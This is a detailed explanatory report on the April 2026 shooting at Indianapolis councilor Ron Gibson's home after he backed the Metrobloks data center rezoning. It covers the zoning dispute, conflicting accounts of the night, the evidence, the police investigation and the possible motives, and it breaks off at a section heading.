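# The police investigation of the April 2026 shooting at Indianapolis councilor Ron Gibson's home

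## The data center dispute before the shooting

Ron Gibson is a Democratic member of the City-County Council, the elected legislature of Indianapolis and Marion County. By his account, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of his home shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, 2026, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a $500 million data center in his district. Gibson had publicly backed the project despite opposition from many nearby residents. The dispute had lasted more than six months by the night of the shooting.

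Data centers are buildings that store and process large amounts of digital information, and the rise of artificial intelligence has set off a rush to build them, according to WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026). People who live near a planned site often object to the noise, the water and electricity the buildings use, and tax breaks for a business that employs few people.

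Indiana attracts developers with cheap land and tax abatements that its legislature approved in 2019. Indianapolis had already been through one large fight, over a Google proposal for more than 400 acres in Franklin Township, on the south side. Google withdrew the proposal.

### The Metrobloks project

Metrobloks, a Los Angeles startup, chose a much smaller site of just under 14 acres near 25th Street and Sherman Drive in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood on the near northeast side. A drive-in theater stood there until the 1980s. Gibson and most reporters called the lot vacant, but the city planner's report in the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Hearing Examiner (January 15, 2026) Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists its current use as truck and trailer parking. Railroad tracks run along the south side, and single-family houses stand across Sherman Drive to the west.

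The same planner's report describes two buildings, of roughly 112,600 and 55,500 square feet, with 36 electrical generators between them. Metrobloks wanted permission to build up to 70 feet high where the zoning rules allow 38. It had no tenant. According to Mirror Indy (2025), a nonprofit newsroom in the city, the company's chief executive, Ernest Popescu, told residents in September 2025 that he planned to rent space to several companies, and he mentioned servers for hospitals, cell phone companies and gaming storage.

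In its report on the April 1 hearing, Mirror Indy (2026) gave an estimate of $10 million a year in property tax and a company pledge of $2.5 million for affordable housing and infrastructure in the neighborhood. Popescu said at the hearing that the community money could rise to $20 million, depending on the size of a tax abatement the company was still negotiating. Gibson gave a higher figure in a Facebook post quoted in WRTV's *No Data Centers*, citing early estimates that "at least $20 million and potentially more" could go into the neighborhood.

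Popescu, the company's chief executive, told the September meeting that data centers create few jobs and that those jobs are highly skilled, though construction would bring temporary work. In his letter supporting the project, which Benson (2026) described for Mirror Indy, Gibson argued that it would also bring long-term work, such as landscaping and building maintenance.

### What residents objected to

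Opponents' first concern was pollution, because decades of railroads, lead smelting and other industry had contaminated the ground in Martindale-Brightwood. WFYI's *In long-polluted Martindale-Brightwood, residents challenge new data center proposal* (2025) reports that hundreds of properties needed cleanup because of high lead levels in the soil around the former American Lead plant. Elizabeth Gore, chair of the Martindale-Brightwood Environmental Justice Collaborative, said the neighborhood had worked on soil contamination and land-use protections for more than 16 years. The drive-in site is itself a brownfield, meaning land that past use may have polluted, and the plans added a high-voltage substation and dozens of diesel backup generators.

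A noise study that Metrobloks submitted partly supported the noise complaint. Indianapolis sets no decibel limits, so the study used a limit of 55 decibels at the edge of a residential lot, based on federal guidelines and other Indiana cities. It predicted that the chillers and generators would exceed the recommended levels and proposed sound barriers around both. City staff made barriers a condition of their support for the rezoning.

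The effects on water and power are harder to judge because the reassuring figures come from Metrobloks. In September, residents asked Popescu where the cooling water would come from, and he said he hadn't thought about it but would probably use the city supply. The company later said it would recirculate water in a closed loop, filled once with about 19,000 gallons for one building and 47,500 for the other. It also said it would buy electricity under contracts with the local utility, AES Indiana, and pay the project's utility costs itself. Many residents still expected their bills to rise, a serious concern in a neighborhood where the median household income was about $24,000 at the last census, half the figure for Marion County.

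Residents also complained that nobody had properly consulted them. Metrobloks and residents had scheduled a second public meeting for October 21, 2025, but Paula Brooks of the Hoosier Environmental Council told Mirror Indy (2025) that the company backed out and asked to meet privately with community leaders instead. Metrobloks did not immediately answer the newsroom's questions. At a press conference in February 2026, Shonna Majors, who runs the neighborhood's community center, said residents wanted no more "closed-door deals," according to WFYI's *Martindale Brightwood residents call on Mayor Hogsett to stop data center development* (2026). The speakers wanted Mayor Joe Hogsett to step in, but his office replied that the administration does not get involved in zoning decisions.

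The opposition was broad and well organized. One Voice Martindale-Brightwood, a neighborhood group, hosted the first meeting with the developer and later asked for delays at hearings. Community leaders formed the Protect Martindale-Brightwood Coalition to fight the project, with Brooks as an adviser. Pastors held press conferences, and a state senator and a state representative wrote letters against the rezoning. Nearly 100 people stopped traffic at 25th Street and Sherman Drive on October 13, 2025, three days before Metrobloks filed its petition.

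The recorded opposition up to April 5 consisted of chants, signs, letters and testimony. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* called the gunfire the first time that opposition to data centers in the county had "turned violent." The reporter inferred this, assuming that an opponent of the project fired the shots.

### How a rezoning passes

The land was already zoned industrial, but a lawyer for Metrobloks said a data center there would need rezoning. Indianapolis has no zoning category for data centers, so the company applied to rezone the land as a flexible commercial district, with separate exceptions for height, setback and parking.

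Mirror Indy (2026) explained the process for such a petition in a guide for residents. A city planner reviews the petition and makes a recommendation to a hearing examiner. The examiner then holds a public hearing, where each side gets about 15 minutes and a short rebuttal, and the district's councilor may comment. After the hearing, the examiner recommends approval or denial. If either side appeals, the Metropolitan Development Commission, a nine-member city body that rules on rezoning requests, hears the arguments itself. Otherwise, it adopts the examiner's recommendation.

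A rezoning also needs the consent of the City-County Council, which normally approves the commission's recommendations as a single package, without discussing individual cases. A councilor can use a call-down to take one rezoning out of the package for a separate vote, but a majority of the councilors present must first agree to take it up. Both sides then make their case to the council, and opponents need 15 of the 25 votes to block the project.

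Only the councilor whose district contains the land can call down a project, according to a clarification in WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood data center advances despite months of resident pushback* (2026). The local councilor in Franklin Township had used this power against Google's proposal, and Gibson held it for the Martindale-Brightwood project.

### Gibson's position

Reports differ on how long Gibson has been in office. WRTV wrote that he had served since 2023, while other accounts put him in his third term. He first sat on the council from 2000 to 2007, according to WFYI's *Meet the candidate for City-County Council District 8* (2023). He ran unopposed in the election of November 7, 2023, and his current term began on January 1, 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Ron Gibson*. WRTV's date is therefore the year he was elected, not the year he took office. The current term is his third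 if the eight earlier years count as two four-year terms. He had been back on the council for two years and three months when the shooting happened.

Gibson had been the only councilor to publicly back Google's data center proposal. After the September 23, 2025 meeting, he told reporters that he had given the Metrobloks project initial support, but that his support was "contingent upon neighborhood leaders buying in." On October 11 he emailed residents a list of the company's commitments, and at least one replied that he was not listening to his constituents.

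By January, the condition was no longer mentioned. At a community forum on January 8, 2026, which Gibson hosted with two other Democrats, he said that some data centers were bad for the community, that others "could possibly be a good investment," and that councilors had to tell them apart. A constituent, Jacklyn McMillan Gunn, complained to Mirror Indy (2026) that councilors talked about learning more first while Gibson already supported the data center in her neighborhood. Majors asked the three hosts why they had voted against a symbolic resolution asking developers not to use non-disclosure agreements with local officials. The council had rejected it 13 to 11, with one abstention.

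Gibson also sent the hearing examiner a letter of "strong support" ahead of the hearing planned for January 15. He wrote that his constituents were confusing this project with larger data centers elsewhere, and that the project would not compete with homes for water. His was one of two letters in favor, while several dozen people wrote to oppose the project.

On January 14, nearly two dozen clergy and community members gathered near the site, and the clergy accused Gibson of having "blatantly disrespected" pastors and residents who opposed the project. Gibson told Mirror Indy (2026) that this was false. He said he had met some of the pastors and told them they would have to agree to disagree. His main argument was that the land had sat vacant for nearly 40 years and contributed little to the local economy, and he called the project "a rare and significant opportunity" to put it to use.

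Much of the anger seems to come from the difference between Gibson's September condition and his January letter. In September he had said he would follow neighborhood leaders, and the leaders who spoke publicly opposed the data center. He may have had other leaders in mind, or, as his letter suggests, he may have come to think the objections were mistaken. Residents who had taken the condition as a promise had reason to feel that he had broken it.

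### From the examiner to the commission's vote

Both sides delayed the process. A neighborhood organization used an automatic continuance, or postponement, to move the first hearing from December to January 15. More than 100 people came that day, most of them opposed, and Gunn asked for more time so the council could finish its work on data center rules. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that Gibson spoke against the delay, but the hearing was moved to February 12.

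City staff had by then recommended approval, saying the project fit the light industrial use in the city's plan for the site. On February 12 the examiner, Judy Weerts Hall, also recommended approval. Half an hour before her hearing, six of Gibson's fellow Democrats on the council had asked Metrobloks to pause or withdraw until the city settled its expectations for data centers. The six included Vop Osili and the two men who had shared the stage with Gibson on January 8.

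Opponents appealed, which sent the case to the full commission on March 4. This time Gibson asked for a continuance, and the commission agreed unanimously. He said supporters would spend the next 30 days informing the community about the project's benefits. Erica Davis of the Protect Martindale-Brightwood Coalition saw the request as a retreat on the company's behalf, according to WRTV's *Department of Metropolitan Development Commission approves delay in zoning decision*.

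The commission heard the case for about two hours on April 1. Gibson spoke in favor, and the commission approved the rezoning 6 to 2. The commissioners did not explain their votes. A news photograph taken after the vote shows Gibson smiling while audience members shout at him. State Representative Gregory Porter, who had spoken for the residents, called the decision "a slap in the face" to the neighborhood (Rauworth, 2026, *Metrobloks data center moves forward in Martindale Brightwood after rezoning approval*).

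Gibson spoke in favor of the project but could not have cast one of those votes. The member roster in the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Hearing (April 1, 2026) Meeting Notice* (2026) lists nine commissioners, five appointed by the mayor and four by the council, and he is not among them. Some coverage of the shooting wrongly says he voted. Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026), for example, counts him among the city leaders "who voted 6-2."

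Gibson could have called the petition down when it came before the council, but soon after the commission's vote he wrote in a Facebook post quoted by WRTV, "I do not intend to call it down." He told Mirror Indy that the project had met the land-use standards and that the city should review every project fairly and consistently. He also said he would work to make the company's commitments enforceable.

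That promise made the project's approval almost certain. The six councilors who had sided with the neighborhood could not force a separate vote because the land lay outside their districts, and without a separate vote the council would not hold a hearing on the project. They could vote against it only by voting against every other rezoning in the package. Axios described Gibson's decision as "nearly guaranteeing its passage," and on the day of the commission's vote, WFIU and WTIU's *Controversial data center is approved for Indianapolis neighborhood* (2026) described the project as likely guaranteed.

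A call-down would have given residents a hearing before elected officials, which only Gibson could grant. It might not have stopped the project, since opponents would have needed 15 votes and only six councilors had signed the February statement. The petition was pending before the council on April 5, and the council approved it on May 4.

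## The shooting and its discovery on April 6, 2026

On the night of Easter Sunday, April 5, 2026, Gibson, a single father, was at home with his 8-year-old son, five days after the commission had approved the Metrobloks rezoning. Almost everything reporters learned about the next eight hours came from Gibson. He described the night in a written statement on Monday, in remarks to reporters that evening and in comments to local news organizations, and these accounts differ in several details. The police account begins at about 9 a.m. on Monday, when officers came to the house.

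### The night by the clock

Gibson said in his written statement, which WRTV printed in full, that the shooting happened "between approximately 12:45 a.m. and 12:50 a.m." He did not explain how he knew. The noise woke him, so he was probably giving the time he woke. The Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home* (2026) summarizes the police statement but gives no police estimate of the time, so the five-minute window depends on Gibson's account.

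Gibson wrote that gunfire woke him and his son, and that he "immediately ran" to the boy and reassured him that he was safe. The Indianapolis Recorder adds that he ran to his son's room.

There is less evidence for what he did next. Moneywise's *Indianapolis city councillor says his home was shot at 13 times* paraphrases, without quoting, an interview that Gibson gave to the Indianapolis Star. In that version he woke to several loud bangs close to 1 a.m., did not turn on any lights and went back to bed. Gibson's own words on Monday evening, reported by the news site Indy Politics, also imply that he went back to sleep after the noise: "When I woke up in the morning and saw the gunshots, I was shocked."

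Gibson found the damage in the morning, though no account gives the hour. Moneywise reports that he noticed the bullet holes when he came back from the gym. His remark to reporters could suggest that he saw them as soon as he got up, but it is vague enough to allow for a trip to the gym first. He may have missed them on the way out because he left before daylight or by another door, but Moneywise does not address this.

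The time of the police call is the most certain in the sequence. *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (Weddle, 2026) states that officers went to the house just after 9 a.m. in response to a report of shots fired, and other newsrooms give the same time or "around 9." WRTV, citing police, wrote that Gibson himself reported the attack "early Monday morning." That phrase could suggest a call during the night, but WRTV wrote in the same article that police started their investigation at 9 a.m.

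A little over eight hours passed between the shots and the arrival of police. Gibson says he did not know anyone had shot at his house. Nightingale reports in *Indianapolis city councilor’s home shot up days after backing controversial data center* that Gibson told the television station FOX59 he had not realized there were bullet holes until the morning, and she gives this as the reason for the late report. The explanation fits the other accounts, in which he heard glass break at 1 a.m. but left the lights off and returned to bed, so he would not have seen the holes. It is unclear how much of the eight hours came after he found them. If he spotted them on his way home from the gym, he may have called within minutes.

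A widely read report in Fortune (2026) is inconsistent with this explanation. It said that Gibson "woke up just before 1AM on Monday to find 13 bullet holes" and the note, which would mean he knew about the attack for eight hours before police came. Fortune drew on Gibson's written statement, which did not say when he found the holes or the note, and seems to have treated his waking and the discovery as one event. Gibson's later remarks contradict Fortune's account.

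### The damage to the house

The bullet holes in the front door are the best-supported physical evidence of the attack. The Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department (IMPD) said that its officers found evidence of gunshots fired at the house. The radio station WIBC reported in *Councilor Ron Gibson’s Indy Home Targeted in Shooting* that officers found multiple bullet holes in the front door and a shattered glass storm door. WIBC does not name its source for these details, but they probably came from police, because the article also contains, without quotation marks, a line beginning "we believe" that matches the IMPD statement.

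Photographs support both details. Weddle's article includes a photograph from Gibson of a wooden door with several small holes scattered across it. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* includes images credited to him that also show the broken glass. The Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says someone fired shots at his home* (2026) has a photograph of the damaged door from the council's communications office. It may well belong to the same set, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

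Press photographs taken while investigators were at work are better independent evidence of the bullet holes. *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (Dorgan, 2026) includes one of investigators outside the house, by an Indianapolis Star photographer, and another of them examining bullet holes in the front door. The holes would therefore be well established even without Gibson's account. The evidence for the storm door is WIBC's report and the photographs.

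It is less certain whether any bullet went through the door and into the house. Several newsrooms wrote that someone fired "into" the home, but Gibson wrote "at the front door of my home," and police also described shots fired at the house. Gibson said the dining room table, where his son had been playing with Legos the day before, stood "just steps from where those bullets struck," but this does not establish that a bullet entered the room. In WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*, he says he had "shielded" his son from certain rooms of the house. Damage indoors would be one reason to do so, but WIBC does not give the reason.

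### The number of rounds

Gibson wrote that 13 rounds were fired, and most newsrooms repeated that number. He seems to have been less exact when he spoke on Monday evening. Indy Politics reported his estimate as between 13 and 15, while WIBC, covering the same appearance, reported "at least 15." Axios also covered his remarks that night but reported 13. Dorgan, relying on FOX59, wrote "roughly 13."

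Most of these figures are compatible. A range of 13 to 15 includes the written number, and "roughly 13" allows for a small error either way, but "at least 15" conflicts with 13. Either Gibson gave more than one figure that evening or WIBC reported the top of his range as a minimum. The published reports do not show which.

Gibson did not say how he arrived at 13 shots. If he took the noise for breaking glass, he cannot have counted the shots as he heard them. The number more likely came from something he or the officers counted at the door later that morning. A count of bullet holes would only approximate the number of shots, because some could have missed the door. Moneywise reported that the house "was struck 13 times," but Gibson's statement gave the number of rounds fired, not the number that hit.

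Police confirmed multiple bullet holes but gave no count in statements reported on April 6 and 7. "About 13" is a fair description of the evidence from those two days if it is attributed to Gibson.

### The note

IMPD did not mention the note in the statement that Mirror Indy (2026) and the Associated Press summarized. Police told Fox News that an evidence technician had photographed the scene and collected evidence, but Dorgan does not list the items. On the day of the shooting, the public therefore knew about the note only from Gibson's account and his photograph of it.

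The photograph is good evidence that a note with those words was at Gibson's door that day, but it cannot show when the note arrived or who put it there. Gibson wrote in his statement that the person who fired the rounds also left the note, but he did not describe seeing anyone. He presumably inferred the connection from finding the two together, a natural inference given how recently he had spoken in favor of the data center.

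Newsrooms agree that the message read "No Data Centers." The caption in Weddle's article describes it as handwritten and prints it in capital letters. A description attached to the same picture has the singular, "no data center," which is almost certainly a slip, because both the caption and Gibson's statement have the plural.

Reports of where the note lay seem to conflict:

- Gibson wrote that it was "on my doorstep."
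- CBS News put it on the doorstep inside a zip-closed bag.
- The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member’s home* put it under the doormat and attributed this to Gibson's statement, although the full text printed by WRTV has only the doorstep.
- Dorgan also had it under the doormat, citing FOX59.

The photograph resolves this. Weddle's article describes a piece of paper in a ziplock bag under a doormat, and the Washington Examiner's *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* (2026) likewise captioned Gibson's picture as a note found under the mat. A doormat normally lies on a doorstep, so each newsroom described part of the same scene. None of them reported when Gibson found the note. A bag under a mat would have been easy to miss in the dark, even for someone who opened the door.

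### What Gibson heard and when he understood it

The differences that are harder to reconcile concern the few minutes after 12:45 a.m., of which Gibson gave at least four accounts. Two of those accounts are available here only as other writers retold them.

| Account | What woke him | What he did next | When he learned of the shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement, Monday | Gunfire | Ran to his son and reassured him | Not stated |
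| Remarks to reporters, Monday evening | Breaking glass | Not stated | In the morning |
| Comments to FOX59, retold | Gunfire | Not stated | In the morning |
| Indianapolis Star interview, retold | Several loud bangs | Left the lights off and went back to bed | On his return from the gym |

The differing descriptions of the sound could both be accurate. Shots fired through a glass storm door produce bangs and the noise of breaking glass, and someone waking up might notice either one first.

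Gibson released his written statement on Monday afternoon, according to Indy Politics, and the Washington Examiner was quoting from it by 3:13 p.m. By then he had seen the holes and police had been to the house. When he wrote that "the sound of gunfire" had woken him, he may have been correctly naming the noise in hindsight, without meaning that he had recognized it at the time. FOX59's version fits this reading, since in it gunfire wakes him but he discovers the bullet holes only in the morning.

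Gibson probably mistook the gunfire for breaking glass, as he said on Monday evening. This version appears in three of the four accounts, fits with his return to bed, and explains why police heard nothing from him until 9 a.m. Read on its own, his written statement suggests that he knew his house was under attack, because it describes him hearing gunfire, running to his son and telling him he was safe. But it does not strictly contradict the later version, since a parent might also run to a child after hearing glass break in the night.

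The accounts of Gibson's son may conflict. Gibson wrote that the noise woke them both, and Axios and WIBC reported the same from his remarks that evening. Indy Politics, reporting on those remarks, wrote that the boy was asleep when the shots were fired, and quoted Gibson as saying, "My son is unaware of any of the events." Both could be true if the boy woke to the noise, calmed down when his father came in and never learned what had caused it. Gibson's comment that he had shielded his son would fit that reading. If Indy Politics meant that the boy slept through the shooting, its report conflicts with Gibson's written statement. Gibson's quoted words are compatible with either reading.

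## The investigation in its first week

IMPD took charge of the case on the morning of April 6, with help from the FBI. Within about a day, police had said what officers found at the house, who was working on the case, and that they believed the shooting was an "isolated, targeted incident." They released little else that week. They named no suspect and described no evidence other than the damage from gunfire.

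### Who runs the case

The Violent Crimes Task Force of IMPD's North District is investigating the shooting with the FBI's assistance, according to a police statement that Mirror Indy (2026) summarized on April 6. In *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home after vote*, Sarnoff (2026) likewise reports that an FBI spokesperson told ABC News that IMPD was leading the investigation and the bureau was assisting. WRTV wrote that the task force and the FBI were both "assisting," which is misleading because the task force is part of IMPD.

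Other IMPD districts have similar task forces. The Southeast District's task force and the department's Violent Crimes Unit and SWAT team arrested a man wanted in a west side homicide, according to WRTV's *Suspect in west side homicide taken into police custody*. A community tip had led officers to him.

No published report explains why the FBI joined the Gibson case. The bureau often lends agents to local police and does laboratory work for them, so its involvement does not show that anyone suspected a federal crime.

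Gibson's written statement credited "IMPD, the FBI, and Homeland Security," and he told reporters that evening that all three were involved. He did not say whether he meant the federal department or the Indiana state agency with the same name. He probably meant the federal department, since he named it next to the FBI. Indy Politics reported that the FBI and the "Department of Homeland Security" were both on the scene, and Fox News (2026) repeated a FOX59 report that the department was assisting. But the newsrooms may have relied on Gibson, and the published remarks from IMPD and the FBI do not mention either Homeland Security agency. It remains unclear which one took part and what it did.

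### What police disclosed

From April 6 to 12, police disclosed little beyond the 9 a.m. call, the damage and the evidence technician's visit. They said that nobody was hurt, that detectives believed the shooting was an "isolated, targeted incident," and that they had not identified a suspect. The Indianapolis Recorder reported that police also asked anyone with information to contact IMPD or Crime Stoppers of Central Indiana, a tip line.

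All of this seems to date from April 6 and 7. Coverage from the rest of the week adds no facts from police, and IMPD did not immediately reply to Fortune's request for comment.

None of the reports mentions a reward. In July, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) offered $5,000 for information leading to an arrest in another Indianapolis shooting, the killing of a gang member, according to WIBC's *ATF Offers Reward for Info on Fatal Shooting of Grundy Gang Member* (2026). Crime Stoppers programs commonly pay for tips that lead to an arrest, so a caller in the Gibson case might have been paid even without a special reward.

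### What "isolated, targeted incident" means

The Indiana Lawyer reports that detectives believed the shooting was "targeted" and "isolated." "Targeted" means that the shooter chose this house or someone in it, which rules out random gunfire and stray bullets from a fight between other people. "Isolated" means that detectives did not connect the shooting to other crimes. Police often use the word to reassure neighbors that they are in no general danger.

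IMPD used "isolated" in this sense again in June, after an argument near Monument Circle ended with two women wounded. *IMPD Stands by Downtown Safety After Weekend Shooting* (Hedrick, 2026) quotes an IMPD sergeant as saying, "We believe this is an isolated incident at the moment." Police did not think it was connected to other recent violence downtown. As the words "at the moment" suggest, such judgments are provisional. Detectives judged the Gibson shooting isolated on the first day, probably before any laboratory had finished work on the evidence.

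Neither "isolated" nor "targeted" identifies a motive. In January 2026 the police chief of Columbus, Ohio, called the killing of a couple a targeted attack related to domestic violence, according to WYSU's *Ballistics and vehicle evidence links ex-husband to Tepe murders, Columbus police say* (2026). A targeted attack can therefore have an entirely private motive. The words also leave open how many people took part, since a group can carry out an isolated attack.

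Gibson was more definite than the police, telling reporters on Monday evening, "It's obvious that it was a targeted attack," according to WIBC. CBS News wrote that the shooting appeared to be politically motivated, and Sarnoff wrote that it appeared to be linked to the recent vote. Both were reporters' inferences, based largely on the note. IMPD did not publicly state a motive that week.

### What police did not disclose

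In the remarks that newsrooms published, police did not say:

- what kind of gun the shooter used, or its caliber;
- whether officers recovered bullets or cartridge cases, the metal shells that most semi-automatic guns eject when fired;
- whether any camera had recorded the shooter or a vehicle;
- what the shooter looked like, or whether there was more than one;
- where the shooter stood;
- whether anyone had reported gunfire during the night;
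- whether they believed that the shooter had left the note.

Police may have had evidence they did not release. Detectives often hold back details that only the culprit would know, so that they can test tips and confessions. Practice varies, though. After someone shot at a house in Clarksville, Indiana, in 2022, a news release disclosed that officers had found shell casings in the driveway, Louisville Public Media (2022) reported. Local news outlets had identified the house as the police chief's. IMPD may have withheld such a detail, or it may have found no casings.

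The lack of any reported call during the night is more surprising, because thirteen shots are loud and police seem to have received no report until 9 a.m. When someone fired dozens of rounds near a home on the south side in June, several residents called 911 and neighbors shared surveillance video, according to *South Side Indy Home Targeted by Gunfire* (Hedrick, 2026). Gibson's neighbors may have slept through the noise or mistaken it for something else, as he did. It is also possible that someone called and no newsroom learned of it.

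Reports of neighbors' cameras are just as limited. Indy Daily Brief's *Spike in shootings and downtown violence*, an automated news summary from April 8, mentions neighbors who felt on edge and were installing new cameras. This is weak evidence, and cameras installed afterward could not have recorded the shooting. No report establishes whether any nearby house already had a camera.

### How investigators work such evidence

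No source confirms that IMPD or the FBI did more than photograph the scene and collect evidence. The other steps described here are the usual ones after a shooting at a house.

Cartridge cases are often the most useful find. When a semi-automatic gun fires, the firing pin dents the base of the cartridge. The pressure drives the base back against the breech face, the metal surface behind it, and other parts scratch the case as they pull it out and throw it clear. These marks vary from gun to gun. The ATF runs a national database of images of them, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network, and a comparison usually goes as follows:

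1. A technician photographs each case where it lies and collects it. If the laboratory wants to look for DNA, someone swabs the case before others handle it.
2. An operator places the case under a specialized microscope and records the marks on its base.
3. Software searches the database for similar marks and ranks the closest images.
4. A trained reviewer looks at the candidates. A likely match becomes a lead, meaning a possible link between two shootings.
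5. If prosecutors need proof for court, a firearms examiner compares the actual cases side by side under a microscope and decides whether the same gun fired them.

A ballistic match connects a shooting to a gun or to another shooting. Because guns change hands, detectives still have to show who held the gun that night.

If Gibson's figure of 13 rounds is about right, the shooter probably used a semi-automatic, since most revolvers hold no more than eight. Semi-automatics eject their spent cases, which revolvers keep inside. Officers could still have found few cases or none, because the shooter might have picked them up or fired from inside a car, where some would have landed on the floor. A full set of cases would give the best count of the rounds fired.

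The spiral grooves in a gun's barrel scratch each bullet, so if police later find a gun, an examiner can fire test shots and compare their scratches with those on the bullets from the scene. The bullet holes can also show where the shooter was. When a bullet passes through a door and then hits a wall, investigators can run a rod or a laser through the two points and extend the line outward. Several such lines give a rough position. At Gibson's house, they might distinguish a shooter on the doorstep from one in the street or in a vehicle. A bullet that stopped in the door would give a much shorter line and a less reliable angle.

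The order of the tests on the note and its plastic bag matters because one test can ruin the evidence for another. An examiner would normally first photograph both and look for faint impressions on the paper, left by writing on the sheet above it in a pad. Wetting the paper can destroy these impressions. Swabs for DNA usually come next, perhaps from the seal of the bag, where fingers press hardest. To find fingerprints, laboratories treat paper with chemicals that react with sweat residue, and plastic with superglue vapor, which hardens on the ridges of a print.

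Police can search fingerprints and DNA profiles in state and federal databases, but these mostly cover people with an earlier arrest or conviction, so a clear print from someone with no record could match nobody. Police would also need to rule out Gibson and anyone else who had touched the bag. A match would show only that a person had handled the bag or the paper at some point, possibly at home before someone else took it.

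Handwriting is likely to be the weakest of these. An examiner compares the shapes, proportions and joins of letters with a suspect's known writing, so the method helps little until there is a suspect. The note also offers very little to compare, because it has only 13 letters, nine of them different, and all are capitals, which many people write less distinctively than their ordinary hand.

Searching camera and phone records depends on a good estimate of when the shooting happened, and Gibson gave a five-minute window. Officers would go from house to house asking for footage soon after the shooting, because many home systems record over old video. They would check that each camera's clock was right, then follow a person or car from one camera to the next. In the Columbus case, neighborhood video showed a vehicle arriving before the killings and leaving afterward, WYSU reported. With a court's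 approval, police can also ask phone companies which phones connected to nearby towers. In a city, the list can include many people who were asleep at home. It becomes useful when detectives can compare it with a suspect, a car or a second location, but it doesn't help if the shooter left the phone at home.

IMPD brought murder charges in August 2026 in cases where police had combined several of these methods. One concerned a man killed in an apartment near the state fairgrounds in January 2025. *Man Served Murder Warrant In 2025 Indy Killing* (Hedrick, 2026) reports that police recovered a shell casing but no gun. Surveillance video placed the man later charged at the apartment that day, and a witness told investigators that he had a gun and got into an argument. Police arrested him in an unrelated gun case in July 2025, and investigators described ammunition from that arrest as consistent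 with the casing. He denied the killing.

WIBC's *Four Arrested in Separate Indy Murders After Key DNA, Ballistics* (2026) reports stronger ballistic evidence in the same case. It cites court records that matched the fatal bullet to a gun for which the man had already gone to prison. A matched bullet points to one gun, while "consistent" ammunition narrows the possibilities only a little because many guns fire the same ammunition. The article also describes a second case, a May 2026 killing at a motel, in which investigators recovered DNA from a firearm, and it credits public tips and surveillance footage.

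These cases are an imperfect guide to Gibson's. They were homicides, which usually get more detectives and laboratory time than a shooting that hurt nobody. They are also successes, so they do not show how often the same methods fail. But the charge in the fairgrounds case came 19 months after the killing, which suggests that a lack of visible progress in the first week means little.

### The note as evidence of motive

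The note left at Gibson's door is the best public evidence of why someone shot at the house. Its message and location both fit the dispute. Based on these facts, opposition to data centers is the most likely motive.

That conclusion depends on two assumptions, and police publicly confirmed neither that week. The first is that the shooter, or someone working with the shooter, left the note. No published account establishes when anyone had last looked under the doormat, so an angry resident could have left the note in protest after the commission's vote, unaware that a shooting would follow. Either a protester or a shooter who had planned ahead might have used the plastic bag to keep the note dry until someone found it.

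The same person or group probably left the note and fired the shots, since it would be a considerable coincidence if a peaceful protester and an unrelated gunman had both chosen the same doorstep within a few days. If so, the note may well have come first, because putting it under the doormat after firing 13 rounds would have meant staying at the door when neighbors might be looking out. If photographs of the scene show undisturbed glass from the storm door on top of the mat, that would suggest the note was already underneath when the shots broke the glass.

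The second assumption is that the message gives the shooter's real motive. Someone with a private grudge could have written it to send detectives after the project's opponents. This would have taken no special knowledge, because the fight over the project had been in the local news for months and Gibson's part in it was public. Nothing published points to such a deception, and it is less likely than a sincere message, but detectives would normally ask a victim about other threats and quarrels before ruling it out.

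Even if the note was sincere, it does not show who wrote it. It is unsigned, makes no specific demand and does not mention Gibson, Metrobloks or the neighborhood. Data center opponents across the country use similar words. Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* describes a Facebook group called "Say NO to Data Centers," where many commenters applauded the shooting. The writer could have been a neighbor worried about diesel generators or a stranger who had read about the vote online.

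For the same reason, the message is not evidence against the local campaign. CBS News reported that the Protect Martindale-Brightwood Coalition denied any connection to messages at the scene. The coalition could not vouch for everyone who shared its view of the project, but sharing that view does not connect anyone to the shooting. Gibson did not claim to understand the shooter's reasoning. "I would just ask why," he said in remarks reported by Indy Politics.

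### How extremism researchers read the shooting

Two extremism researchers discussed the shooting with reporters that week. In the published interviews, neither attributed it to a particular group or ideology.

Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, told the Associated Press that data centers had become a target for extremists with anti-technology, anti-government and pro-environment views. She also said that local disputes had made them a symbol for grievances from across the political spectrum. The AP reported that the details of the Indianapolis case were not yet clear. If Abrams is right about the range of grievances, the three-word note is very weak evidence of its writer's wider politics, because people with opposite views could have written it.

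In her interview with Heatmap, Abrams traced some of the risk of violent opposition to technology to the long history of environmental sabotage, citing a left-wing group's arson attack on a Tesla factory in Germany. The article also mentions ecofascism, which combines environmental and far-right ideas, and angry individuals with no developed ideology. Abrams worried that online discussions could become echo chambers in which people come to accept violence as a way to settle disputes.

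Clara Broekaert, a research analyst at the Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies extremism and terrorism, had surveyed public online discussion of data centers. Most of it was only negative opinion, but since early 2024 she had seen a spike in talk of physical action against data centers and the people involved in them. Calls for arson and sabotage were the most common, but threats against developers' employees and supportive politicians were increasing. She linked the anger to fears about quality of life and water, and to economic disillusionment.

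Broekaert did not expect "a huge uptick in violence against people" and was more worried about sabotage. Heatmap's reporter predicted further attacks on both structures and people, and called the shooting the third sign that year that the anger could turn violent. The other two incidents, neither of which involved gunfire, were much weaker evidence of physical attacks. In February police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man over threats to shoot a developer's employees, and in March a California company sued activists, alleging that they had suggested assassinating people involved in its project.

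## Statements and the council's response

By the end of April 6, Gibson, council leaders from both parties, the mayor, the developer and a neighborhood group fighting the project had condemned the shooting. Their statements added almost no evidence. Several of the speakers treated the data center dispute as the motive, though police had not named one. The council approved the Metrobloks rezoning four weeks later, and over the summer the city stopped approving new data centers. No published account attributes either decision to the shooting.

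### Gibson's statements

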